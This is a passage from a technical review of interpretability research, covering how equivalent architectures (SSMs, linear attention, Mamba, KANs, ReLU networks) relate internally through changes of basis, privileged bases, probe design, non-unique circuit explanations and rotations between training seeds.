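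Wang and colleagues found that this difference has large effects when they trained ReLU networks and KANs on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The ReLU networks learned the slow waves first and still had difficulty with the fast ones after 80,000 steps, even when very deep and wide. KANs with a sufficiently fine grid and enough layers learned nearly all frequencies at the same time, within 8,000 steps. Their analysis of a one-layer KAN suggests the same cause. Gradient descent on this KAN makes progress at similar rates in all directions, except for a few that leave the function unchanged. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the rates become very unequal as the width grows. A drawback of the KANs' more even progress is that they also fitted noise more readily.

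Ni and colleagues separated what a network can represent from what it learns. They took four functions, including $e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$ and a function of 100 variables, on which Liu and colleagues had found that trained KANs improve faster with size than trained MLPs. Ni and colleagues built KANs from the known formulas, without training, and converted them algebraically into MLPs with the activation $\sigma_3$. These MLPs had more parameters than the KANs, but they computed the same functions and therefore had the same error before any training. So MLPs can represent the solutions that Liu and colleagues' trained MLPs did not reach.

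Converting a trained ReLU network into a KAN preserves the solution that ReLU training found. If trained KANs turn out to be easier to interpret because training splines produces simpler curves, the converted network won't gain that advantage.

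## What an equivalence proof leaves open about internal coordinates

Input-output equivalence does not determine how the vectors inside one model relate to those inside the other. In some of the conversions above, the vectors stay the same and only their coordinates change, while in others the new model computes different quantities. A finding about one model carries over to the other by a simple formula only if the vectors are the same, although people loosely call both kinds of conversion a change of basis.

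### Three operations that go by one name

A change of basis uses one invertible matrix to give every vector in a space new coordinates. The S4 lemma relates two states in this way, so they have the same number of entries, each determines the other, and every linear measurement on one has an exact counterpart on the other.

Going from recurrent form to attention form changes the order of summation. No invertible matrix maps the state to the list of contributions, because many lists are compatible with the same state and query.

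Converting a KAN into a ReLU network regroups its units. If a KAN node has value $x$ and its outgoing curves all bend at 0, the ReLU network replaces it with the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Their difference is $x$, so a fixed linear map recovers the node's value from the neurons. No linear map recovers the neurons from $x$, because each neuron is a nonlinear function of $x$. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight-line prediction of either neuron from $x$ leaves a fifth of the neuron's variance unexplained. A tool that compares activations by linear fits would therefore rate these two networks as only partly similar, although the conversion is exact.

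| Equivalence | What changes |
|---|---|
| S4 before and after diagonalization | coordinates of the state |
| Linear attention and its recurrent form | order of the sum |
| SSM with one shared decay and masked attention | order of the sum |
| Mamba layer with and without its decay | coordinates of the state, by an amount that depends on the text |
| KAN and ReLU network | grouping of units |
| Spline weights and multi-weight MLP layer on a fixed grid | coordinates of the weights, not of the activations |

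### The state of an SSM

Let $T$ be an invertible matrix (no longer the length of the text), and let the new state be $h'_t=Th_t$. As in the S4 lemma, with $T$ in the role of $V^{-1}$, the outputs stay the same if

$$A'_t=TA_tT^{-1},\qquad B'_t=TB_t,\qquad C'_t=T^{-\top}C_t$$

where $T^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The new model belongs to the same architecture only if $A'_t$ has the form that the architecture prescribes. In Mamba-2, $A_t=a_tI$, and $T(a_tI)T^{-1}=a_tI$ for every $T$, so the recurrence allows any invertible matrix.

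The example with one shared decay ended with the state $(1.5,2.5)$, and the query $(1,2)$ gave the output 6.5. Let $T$ add the second coordinate to the first. The keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ become $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The state becomes $(4,2.5)$, the query becomes $(1,1)$, and the output is still 6.5. The original coordinates split this output into 1.5 and 5, and the new ones split it into 4 and 2.5. Both splits sum exactly to 6.5, and the recurrence gives no basis for preferring one.

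The three tokens still contribute 0.5, 3 and 3, because $T$ cancels in the product $C_t^\top A_t\cdots A_{s+1}B_s$. Rochau proves that every fixed change of basis preserves the token-to-token weights. Token 2's contribution is therefore a property of the layer, while a claim about the second state coordinate also depends on the choice of axes.

Other common measurements also depend on the choice of coordinates. The keys of the first two tokens are orthogonal in the original coordinates and 45 degrees apart in the new ones, so the angle between two keys has no fixed meaning in this recurrence. Sparse autoencoders trained on equivalent models may learn different features. If $T$ stretches one coordinate tenfold, squared reconstruction errors in that coordinate count a hundred times as much. One remedy is to measure the error after applying the model's queries, since the layer's outputs do not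 depend on $T$.

In DeltaNet, the angle between keys does have a meaning, because the layer corrects what the state already returns for the new key. The part of its transition that acts on the old state is $I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top$, which $T$ turns into

$$I-\beta_t\,(Tk_t)(T^{-\top}k_t)^\top$$

This has the required form with the new key $Tk_t$ only if $T^{-\top}k_t=Tk_t$. If that holds for all keys, $T$ preserves lengths and angles, so it is a rotation or a reflection.

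Mamba-1 leaves less freedom because its coordinates decay separately. If only the first coordinate halves, the same $T$ as before gives

$$T\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}T^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new transition moves content from the second coordinate to the first, which Mamba-1 cannot do. More generally, suppose $A$ and $A'=TAT^{-1}$ are both diagonal. Then $TA=A'T$, so $T_{ij}a_j=a'_iT_{ij}$, and $T_{ij}$ can be nonzero only if $a'_i=a_j$. If the decays $a_j$ all differ, each row of $T$ has exactly one nonzero entry, so $T$ can only reorder and rescale the coordinates.

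This makes the axes of a Mamba-1 state recoverable. If someone multiplied the state by an unknown invertible matrix, a researcher could recover the original axes, up to order and scale, by computing the eigenvectors of the transitions. This doesn't work in Mamba-2, where every direction is an eigenvector. However, the Mamba-1 axes are identifiable because each has its own rate of forgetting, and a coordinate with its own rate need not represent a separate concept.

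### The rest of the Mamba-2 block

For $T$ to be a function-preserving reparameterization of a whole Mamba-2 block, the block must also be able to compute $TB_t$ and $T^{-\top}C_t$ from its input. The obstacle is in this computation, which happens before the recurrence. The gate, the normalization and the output matrix don't restrict $T$, because it has already cancelled in the recurrence output they receive.

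As Rochau notes, Mamba-2 applies its short convolution to $B$ and $C$ as well as to $x$. The convolution has a separate filter for each coordinate, and a single filter generally cannot produce a mixture of two coordinates with different filters. The only coordinate changes left are permutations and rescalings. The standard implementation applies SiLU after the convolution, which rules out rescalings because $\mathrm{SiLU}(2s)$ is not $2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s)$. Only permutations remain, and heads that share $B$ and $C$ must share the permutation.

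A complete Mamba-2 layer therefore has a privileged basis in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, although the recurrence in the duality theorem does not. In Mamba-1, $B$ and $C$ are linear functions of vectors that have already passed through the convolution, so rescaling remains possible. Mamba-2's recurrence alone allows more freedom in the choice of coordinates than Mamba-1's, but its whole block allows less.

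A researcher can still analyze a trained Mamba-2 in any basis by applying $T$ after the SiLU. The privileged basis is a reason to look at the model's own axes first, although features need not align with them.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A softmax head uses its queries and keys only through their inner products, so multiplying all keys by an invertible matrix $T$ and all queries by $T^{-\top}$ leaves the head's output unchanged. So does multiplying the values by an invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that no other changes to a multi-head attention layer's weights preserve its function, apart from reordering the heads.

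Their theorem requires that queries, keys and values have no more dimensions than the residual stream, and that each head's query-key product $W_QW_K^\top$ and value-output product $W_VW_O$ have the largest possible rank. The heads of a model must also have different query-key products. If two heads shared one, they would compute the same attention weights, and one could shift part of the value-output product from one head to the other without changing the sum of their outputs. Tran and colleagues show that the outputs of heads with different query-key products cannot cancel each other on all inputs. They say that randomly initialized models generally meet all the conditions.

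In query-key space, a softmax head has the same freedom to change coordinates as the Mamba-2 recurrence. The softmax is nonlinear, but it acts across tokens, on inner products that don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The angle between two keys is therefore as arbitrary as it is in the recurrence.

Tran and colleagues' setting has no rotary position encoding (RoPE). With RoPE, $T$ must also commute with the rotations for every distance between tokens. If each pair of coordinates rotates at a different speed, $T$ can only rotate and scale within each pair.

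*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows how layer normalization limits the freedom to multiply the residual stream by any invertible $M$. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. After merging its learned scales and shifts into the matrices that follow, one can still apply rotations that keep the vector $(1,\dots,1)$ fixed. The skip connections, which carry the stream past each layer unchanged, require the same rotation at every layer.

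van Nierop counts the redundant parameters in a stack with $n_t$ layers, $n_h$ heads per layer, head dimension $d_h$ and stream dimension $d_e$ as

$$2n_tn_hd_h^2+\tfrac12(d_e-1)(d_e-2)$$

For the smallest GPT-2, this gives 1,473,409 parameters, only 1.3 percent of the model but enough to change every coordinate of every query, key, value and residual vector. The paper's figure of 201 million for the largest LLaMA model is too high because it doesn't account for the restriction imposed by RoPE, which lowers the count to roughly 120 million. The paper also claims that the nonlinearity in the MLP leaves no freedom, but neurons can still be reordered and, with ReLU, rescaled.

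### Neurons and edge functions

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the known symmetries of common layers. For a hidden layer $W_2\sigma(W_1x)$, these include the invertible matrices that commute with $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is the identity, all invertible matrices do. If $\sigma$ applies the same function to every coordinate, permutations always do. ReLU also allows positive rescaling, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cs)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ for $c>0$, and tanh allows sign flips.

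Suppose we triple the weights into the first neuron of the ReLU network for $|x_1-x_2|$ and divide its outgoing weight by three. The neuron's activation triples, but the network still computes the same function. A strongly active ReLU neuron is therefore not necessarily an important one, because its effect also depends on its outgoing weights.

The nodes of a KAN can also be reordered, and their values can be multiplied by any nonzero number or shifted by a constant, without changing the network's output. The incoming curves stretch or shift vertically and the outgoing curves horizontally, so all of them keep their general shape. This assumes that the grid can stretch and shift with the values. In KANs with the usual SiLU term, only the reordering is exact, because a stretched or shifted SiLU is neither a multiple of SiLU nor a spline.

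Mixing nodes usually destroys the KAN form. Suppose a network has the nodes $x_1$ and $x_2$, and someone replaces them with $u$ and $v$ such that $x_1=u+v$ and $x_2=u-v$. An outgoing edge function $x_1^2$ becomes

$$(u+v)^2=u^2+2uv+v^2$$

The product $uv$ is not a function of $u$ plus a function of $v$, so no single KAN layer can compute it from these nodes. If the next node needs only $x_1^2+x_2^2$, however, the mixed terms cancel and leave $2u^2+2v^2$. Such cancellation is possible only if every edge function leaving the mixed nodes is a straight line or a parabola with suitable coefficients. A KAN whose edge functions have more complicated shapes therefore has a strongly privileged basis.

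The curves themselves are less firmly determined if a node has only one incoming edge. To compute $e^{\sin x}$, a KAN can put a sine on one edge and an exponential on the next, or a straight line on one and all of $e^{\sin x}$ on the other, and knowing the function doesn't settle which. If a node adds two inputs that vary independently, its value can only be rescaled and shifted, because any other change would stop it from being a sum of one-variable functions.

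| Internal vector | Changes that preserve the function and the architecture |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys of a softmax head without RoPE | any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys of a softmax head with RoPE | rotating and stretching within each pair of coordinates |
| Residual stream with layer normalization | one rotation for the whole stack that fixes $(1,\dots,1)$ |
| State of the Mamba-2 recurrence | any invertible matrix |
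| State of a complete Mamba-2 layer | permutations |
| State of a Mamba-1 layer with distinct decays | permutations and rescaling |
| State of the DeltaNet recurrence | rotations and reflections |
| Hidden neurons of a ReLU network | permutations and positive rescaling |
| Nodes of a KAN with adjustable grids and no SiLU term | permutations, rescaling and shifts |

Transformers and recurrent models both contain some vectors whose axes can be chosen with a great deal of freedom and others whose axes can be chosen with very little. The table therefore does not support the idea that only transformers have meaningful axes.

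### One basis for every input

A layer may have transitions that look complicated and still be a diagonal SSM in other coordinates. Rochau's criterion for this is a classical theorem of linear algebra. One fixed basis diagonalizes every transition the layer can produce, for any input and at any step, exactly when each transition is diagonalizable and any two commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result.

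Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and gated linear attention meet the condition because their transitions are diagonal matrices or multiples of the identity. Mamba-3 meets it if complex numbers are allowed, because rotations of the same pairs of coordinates commute. S4 has a single constant transition, which only needs to be diagonalizable. Rochau concludes that the recurrences of all these layers differ mainly in how they set the decay, rotation, writing and reading of each coordinate. In the right basis, content written to one coordinate never moves to another, so a researcher can follow each coordinate separately.

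DeltaNet fails the test, even though each of its transitions is diagonalizable. Suppose one token leaves $(0,1)$ in the state, and a later token reads the state with the query $(1,2)$. Between them come a token with key $(1,0)$ and write strength 1, and a token with key $(1,1)$ and write strength $\tfrac12$. Their effects on what the first token left are

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

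If $P$ comes first, it leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged, $R$ then maps it to $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the query gives $\tfrac12$. If $R$ comes first, it maps $(0,1)$ to $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $P$ then maps that to $(0,\tfrac12)$, and the query gives 1. The first token's weight therefore depends on the order of the tokens in between. $P$ is diagonal in the standard basis and $R$ is diagonal in a basis rotated by 45 degrees, so no single basis makes both diagonal.

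Two transitions of this kind commute only if their keys are parallel or orthogonal, or if one of the write strengths is zero. A trained DeltaNet could use only such keys, but keys computed from real text will normally point in many directions. RWKV-7, another recent recurrent layer, fails for a similar reason. A constant transition can also fail, as in the older H3 layer, where one part moves each entry of its state one place along and drops the last. This shift has no basis of eigenvectors.

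Rochau turns the dependence on order into a test of the token-to-token weights. The test swaps two tokens that lie between an earlier and a later token, and checks whether the weight between the outer two changes. If it does, masked linear attention with any finite state size cannot produce that weight, provided that queries, keys and decays depend only on the current token and follow the same rule at every position. In a layer with a short convolution, the test has to swap the convolution's output vectors, since swapping the original tokens would also change their neighbors' keys. An unchanged weight is inconclusive, because the same swap may change the weight for a different query.

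### Bases that depend on the text

The requirement that the basis be fixed is essential. Suppose that it may differ at every step and depend on the text so far. If the transitions are invertible, one can then define a new state

$$\tilde h_t=(A_t\cdots A_1)^{-1}h_t$$

and substituting this into the SSM update gives

$$\tilde h_t=\tilde h_{t-1}+(A_t\cdots A_1)^{-1}B_tx_t$$

This basis removes the transition for Mamba and also for DeltaNet, as long as no write erases a direction completely. If we allowed such a basis, almost all linear recurrent layers would be equivalent to plain addition with the same state size, and the word "equivalent" would no longer distinguish between them.

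In the example with shared decay, dividing the three states by the accumulated decays 1, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$ gives $(2,0)$, $(2,6)$ and $(6,10)$, a running sum without decay. As when the decays were moved into the keys, the drawback is that what a token adds to the sum now depends on the entire text so far.

Findings about the original state also no longer transfer. Suppose a concept is present whenever the second coordinate of that state exceeds 3. In the new coordinates, the threshold is 12 at this point in this text and different everywhere else. If every coordinate has its own decay, even the direction that tracks the concept changes from one text to the next.

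This matters in practice for Mamba-3. According to Rochau, its code builds the rotations into reading and writing instead of rotating the state, so the state is stored in a basis that depends on the text. A pair of coordinates that would be $(1,0)$ in the rotating form is stored as $(1,0)$ if the angles so far add up to zero, and as $(0,-1)$ if they add up to 90 degrees. A sparse autoencoder trained on the stored states would receive the same content in many orientations and might learn a separate feature for each. The code has to keep the accumulated angles to continue a text, so a researcher can use them to rotate the states back before the analysis.

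An equivalence claim becomes informative again when the maps for queries, keys and decays may depend only on the current token. Rochau proves that, under this condition, SSMs with one fixed diagonalizing basis produce the same tables of weights as masked linear attention, which may need a separate mask for each coordinate. DeltaNet is then outside this class, and the swap test can show this.

### What identical outputs determine

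So far, we have derived the relation between two models from a known conversion. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) instead starts with two models whose scores for every possible next token match on every input, and asks how their final internal vectors must be related.

Let $\gamma(x)$ be the last vector that a model computes for the input $x$, with $d$ entries, and let $\Lambda$ be the readout matrix that turns it into scores. If a second model has the same scores, then $\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x)=\Lambda\gamma(x)$. A matrix of rank $d$ with $d$ columns has a left inverse $\Lambda_*^+$, so

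$$\gamma_*(x)=\Lambda_*^+\Lambda\,\gamma(x)$$

The matrix $\Lambda_*^+\Lambda$ is the same for all inputs. It is invertible if both readout matrices have rank $d$ and the final vectors span the whole $d$-dimensional space. If the readouts have bias terms, the relation may include a constant shift, which makes it affine. The derivation does not depend on how the models compute their final vectors, so one could be a transformer and the other an SSM.

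The theorem covers only one layer, and its assumptions are strict. They require the models to agree exactly on all inputs, which two separately trained models never do. They also imply that the models' final vectors have the same width, because that width equals the rank of the table of all scores. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version too, but its possible error grows if the readout nearly ignores some direction. Two models can then differ considerably along that direction with no visible effect on their scores.

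For earlier layers, equal outputs imply much less, as the attention and recurrent forms of a single layer show.

Lee and Kondor use their theorem to decide which probes make sense. A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from internal vectors. They argue that a suitable family of probes should give the same answers after an affine change of coordinates, and they prove that, among families spanned by finitely many continuous functions, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify. Linear probes are the case of degree 1. Probes restricted to a few coordinates don't qualify, because a probe that uses one coordinate in one basis may need all of them in another. This is a good argument where the axes are arbitrary, but if the architecture has a privileged basis, restricting a probe to a few neurons can be a reasonable hypothesis about the model.

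For models of different widths, they propose ignoring every direction that no probe responds to. If two models support exactly the same set of linear readings, the remaining spaces match in only one way. This method can be applied at any layer, but it assumes that the models represent the same concepts, which is often what a comparison is meant to test.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, show that nonlinearities can also fix individual axes. Suppose invertible affine maps relate the ReLU inputs of two networks at two adjacent layers. Each neuron in the first layer bends the next layer's input along the surface where its own input is zero. Invertible affine maps neither create nor remove bends, so these surfaces must coincide in the two networks, and each neuron in one network matches a single neuron in the other, up to a factor. This applies only to neurons whose input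 changes sign on the data and whose output the next layer uses. They prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, using its curvature.

They also argue that for sufficiently hard tasks and sufficiently small networks, agreement in the last layer implies agreement in all earlier layers. If so, behavior would determine a network's neurons almost completely. But the networks must have hardly more neurons than the task requires, and it is unclear whether any large language model comes close to that. The argument also requires both networks to have the same kind of bends, so it cannot determine the axes of a Mamba-2 recurrence, which is linear in its state, or match a ReLU neuron to a node in a KAN with smooth splines.

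### When two interpretations count as the same

Two networks can run the same algorithm on quite different vectors. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a formal definition of when they do. It treats an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a circuit, together with an alignment, which is a rule that matches the circuit's variables to the model's. An implementation of the interpretation is any way of filling in the circuit's computations that the simplified model still describes correctly.

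Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure how far each implementation of one interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other, then do the same in the opposite direction. The largest of these distances must be less than some $\varepsilon$. They compare whole sets of implementations because one circuit may fit several algorithms and vice versa, as Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025.

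Nobody can list all implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They change parts of a model that do not affect its behavior on a task, which yields variants with the same interpretation. Given two models, they then check whether a linear comparison of internal vectors distinguishes one model's variants from the other model. If it does not, the two models probably share an interpretation.

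They tested this on transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs with the same solution scored high, pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right person's name, a task for which earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. All these models are transformers, so the experiments do not test comparisons across architectures.

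The theory behind the method also bounds how much two models' interpretations differ. If no linear map relates the models' internal vectors well, their interpretations must differ by at least a certain amount. Similar vectors imply similar interpretations only if each interpretation has a narrow range of implementations. If an interpretation is so vague that it fits many networks, this second bound is too loose to be useful.

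The choice of which alignments to allow matters as much here as the choice of basis did for SSMs. Sun and Toneva cite work by Sutter and colleagues, who found that under mild assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if all alignments are allowed. Bases that depend on the text have the same problem. Allowing only linear maps avoids it, but then the KAN node and the two ReLU neurons that replace it count as partly different.

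The attention and recurrent forms of one layer have a natural alignment in only one direction. At any step, the recorded keys and values determine the state, so the state can serve as a simplified description of them, but the state does not determine the keys and values. An explanation in terms of the state therefore applies to both forms, while an explanation in terms of single tokens applies only to the attention form.

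## Controlled experiments on internal coordinates and competing explanations

Proofs establish which internal differences are possible between models with the same outputs. Researchers have tested which of these differences occur, and whether interpretability methods still work despite them, by keeping the function or the task fixed and varying the model's internals. Nearly all of these experiments stay within one architecture, so applying their results to a comparison between, for example, a transformer and a Mamba model requires further argument.

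### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a single network pass the usual tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

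A common strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues took a network that computes XOR, removed neurons and connections in every possible combination, and ran what remained as a network of its own. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. They found an average of 535.8 sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

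The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test whether certain neurons carry an intermediate value of the algorithm, the experimenter applies activation patching to them and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas for XOR, but found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect score, including at least one for each formula.

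Some of this ambiguity arises because the method's labels have only two values, while a neuron can have more than two activation levels. In a similar XOR network, one neuron's activation is high when both inputs are 0, medium when one is 1, and low when both are 1. With a threshold between high and medium, the neuron computes NOR (neither input is 1). With a threshold between medium and low, it computes NAND (not both inputs are 1). Both labels are correct on all four inputs. The description "falls as the number of 1s rises" would avoid choosing between them. A richer vocabulary would remove some of the 45,543 explanations, but not the 85 circuits.

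As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, although the effect leveled off after four gates. Spare capacity therefore probably contributes to the high counts, and language models may have less of it per task because they use the same weights for many tasks.

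Méloux and colleagues trained a larger MLP to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. An exhaustive search is impossible in a large network, so they searched only the last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these circuits, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues allow that such explanations may still be useful. On a pragmatic view, an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts what the network does or helps someone control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. The attention and recurrent forms of a layer are similar in this respect, and nobody needs to decide which is the real one. This view is less convincing if the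 explanation is meant to predict behavior on new kinds of input, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on new ones.

The paper suggests stricter criteria for readers who want a unique explanation, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. In the paper's experiments, choosing the simplest candidate was not enough to single out one explanation.

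All the networks in this study were MLPs, but the tests it examined apply to any computational graph. If one team reports a circuit in a transformer and another reports a different circuit in a recurrent model, the two models may still work the same way, because each search may have ended at a different valid explanation. Before attributing the difference to the architecture, researchers would have to show that repeated searches in a single model produce the same explanation.

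### One function, many hidden layers

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough that all of its perfect solutions can be described. Its hidden vector is $h=W_1x$ and its output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose the task is to return a two-dimensional input unchanged. The simplest solution uses the identity matrix for both layers. Another is

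$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have hidden vectors at a right angle in the first network. In the second, the hidden vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, about 18 degrees apart. A decoder that recognizes the first input by its first hidden coordinate gets 1 and 0 for the two inputs in the first network, but 1 and 3 in the second. Since $Q$ is invertible, no information is lost, and one could train a new decoder for the second network.

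The networks can also differ in how much information they keep. If the task is to return only $x_1$, one network may have the hidden vector $(x_1,x_2)$ and another $(x_1,0)$. A probe can recover $x_2$ from the first vector but not the second, although neither network uses $x_2$ to compute its output.

Braun and colleagues moved at random through the set of perfect solutions and applied standard comparison methods along the way. A linear decoder trained at the start soon failed, even though the network's outputs never changed. They also used representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks by the inner products between their hidden vectors for different inputs. For unrestricted solutions, the similarity score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. In one solution, they arranged the inputs' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant.

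Noise can distinguish between solutions that are equally accurate without it. In the example, noise on the input has the same effect on both networks, because the product $W_2W_1$ is the same. Noise on the weights does not. If every weight receives independent noise with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error, summed over the two inputs, is approximately

$$2\sigma^2\big(\|W_2\|^2+\|H\|^2\big)$$

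where the columns of $H$ are the two hidden vectors and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. This is $8\sigma^2$ for the first network and $44\sigma^2$ for the second.

Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to noise on the weights all have the same inner products between hidden vectors, so they can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the part of the hidden space that the training inputs occupy. The solutions with the smallest weights also share one set of inner products, though usually not the same set as the noise-robust solutions. Many training methods penalize large weights, so training may narrow the possible transformations of the hidden space from any invertible matrix to rotations and reflections.

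One experiment used ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. In a stricter test, they used only changes that preserve the function exactly, such as rescaling neurons or adding neurons whose output is unused. These changes also altered the similarities between hidden vectors. The altered networks were as accurate as the originals, but adding noise to the weights generally harmed their performance more.

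The residual streams of transformers and Mamba models have a similar freedom. If a probe finds a concept in one architecture but not the other, the difference may come from the solution that training happened to reach. Braun and colleagues did not test sequence models, so we do not know how often this happens in practice.

### Nonlinearities and the choice of axes

The matrix $Q$ does not commute with a ReLU, but later layers might still learn to compensate for a rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a convolutional network that classified small photographs with 92 percent accuracy. They applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest. Retraining did not restore the original accuracy. When they rotated and froze one layer after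 another, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

Training does not always arrive at the same axes, however. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched their neurons as well as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the correlation between matched neurons. Except in the narrowest networks, this correlation was lower than between two untrained networks. A feature therefore has to suit the axes of the nonlinearity, but many different sets of features do. The match improved considerably when the two networks had the same frozen first two blocks, which suggests that a common starting point can determine much of the arrangement.

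In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) applied the nonlinearity along directions other than the neurons' own axes. If features align with neurons only because the nonlinearity acts along those axes, they should align with the new directions instead. The test networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct the image from it.

To see where these vectors point, Bird rotates a cone in the plane containing two of the chosen directions and records the share of vectors inside it. The cone usually extends about 26 degrees to each side of its center. If the vectors cluster around the chosen directions, the share peaks when the cone passes one of them.

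The share was low before training and peaked along the directions of the nonlinearity afterward. In a network with 10 neurons and 20 such directions, the same test found no comparable pattern around randomly chosen directions and only one small peak around the neurons themselves.

The experiment's design supports a causal interpretation. Bird left out normalization and trained with gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect makes coordinates special in transformers. No activation function came directly before the measured layer, so the nonlinearity could not have moved the vectors directly, and training must have moved them by adjusting the weights.

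Alignment varied, with the peaks containing about 90 percent of the data in some planes and almost none in many others. With one arrangement of directions, the vectors consistently pointed away from those directions. Alignment doesn't show that a direction stands for a concept. Bird describes a few directions that seem to respond to vehicles or to sky and water, but the examples are hand-picked, and Bird calls the evidence preliminary.

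These results suggest that comparisons between architectures should consider where each one applies its nonlinearities. A complete Mamba-2 layer applies SiLU to each coordinate of $B$ and $C$, which might pull features toward the axes of the state, whereas nothing in the recurrence itself would. This is only a prediction, because neither Bird nor Brown and colleagues tested a recurrent model or a KAN.

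### Rotations between training runs

The residual stream of a transformer has no coordinatewise nonlinearity to fix its axes. To examine what this means for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on the residual stream of one transformer and applied it to another of the same design, trained from a different random seed. McCann measured reconstruction quality by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse.

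McCann then ran both models on the same text and fitted the rotation $R$ that best maps the second model's activations $A_2$ onto the first model's activations $A_1$:

$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\|A_2O-A_1\|$$

The SAE stayed the same. The experiments used transformers that track nested brackets, each with about 104,000 parameters, and nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters.

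| Models compared | Explained variance before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Small models with shared input and output weights | negative at every internal site | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Small models trained independently | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Nine seeds of Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| One Pythia-70m run, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 |

The ranges for Pythia-70m cover averages at seven places in the model. The comparison within one training run uses a single pair of checkpoints at one layer, where a sparse autoencoder reached 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on.

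The fitted rotations between seeds of Pythia-70m looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Reordering the coordinates reduced the distance only to 29.6, about as much as it would for a random rotation, so the seeds do not use the same axes in a different order. In the small models, sharing the input and output weights made little difference. The distance was still between 9.4 and 10.7, compared with 11.3 for a random rotation in 64 dimensions.

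These results show convincingly that an SAE cannot simply be moved from one seed to another. They are weaker evidence that the seeds share features, because high explained variance is easy to reach. In the small models, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. This noise has no learned features beyond its covariance, yet the SAE reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Much of the recovery may therefore come only from the rotation lining up the directions of greatest variance.

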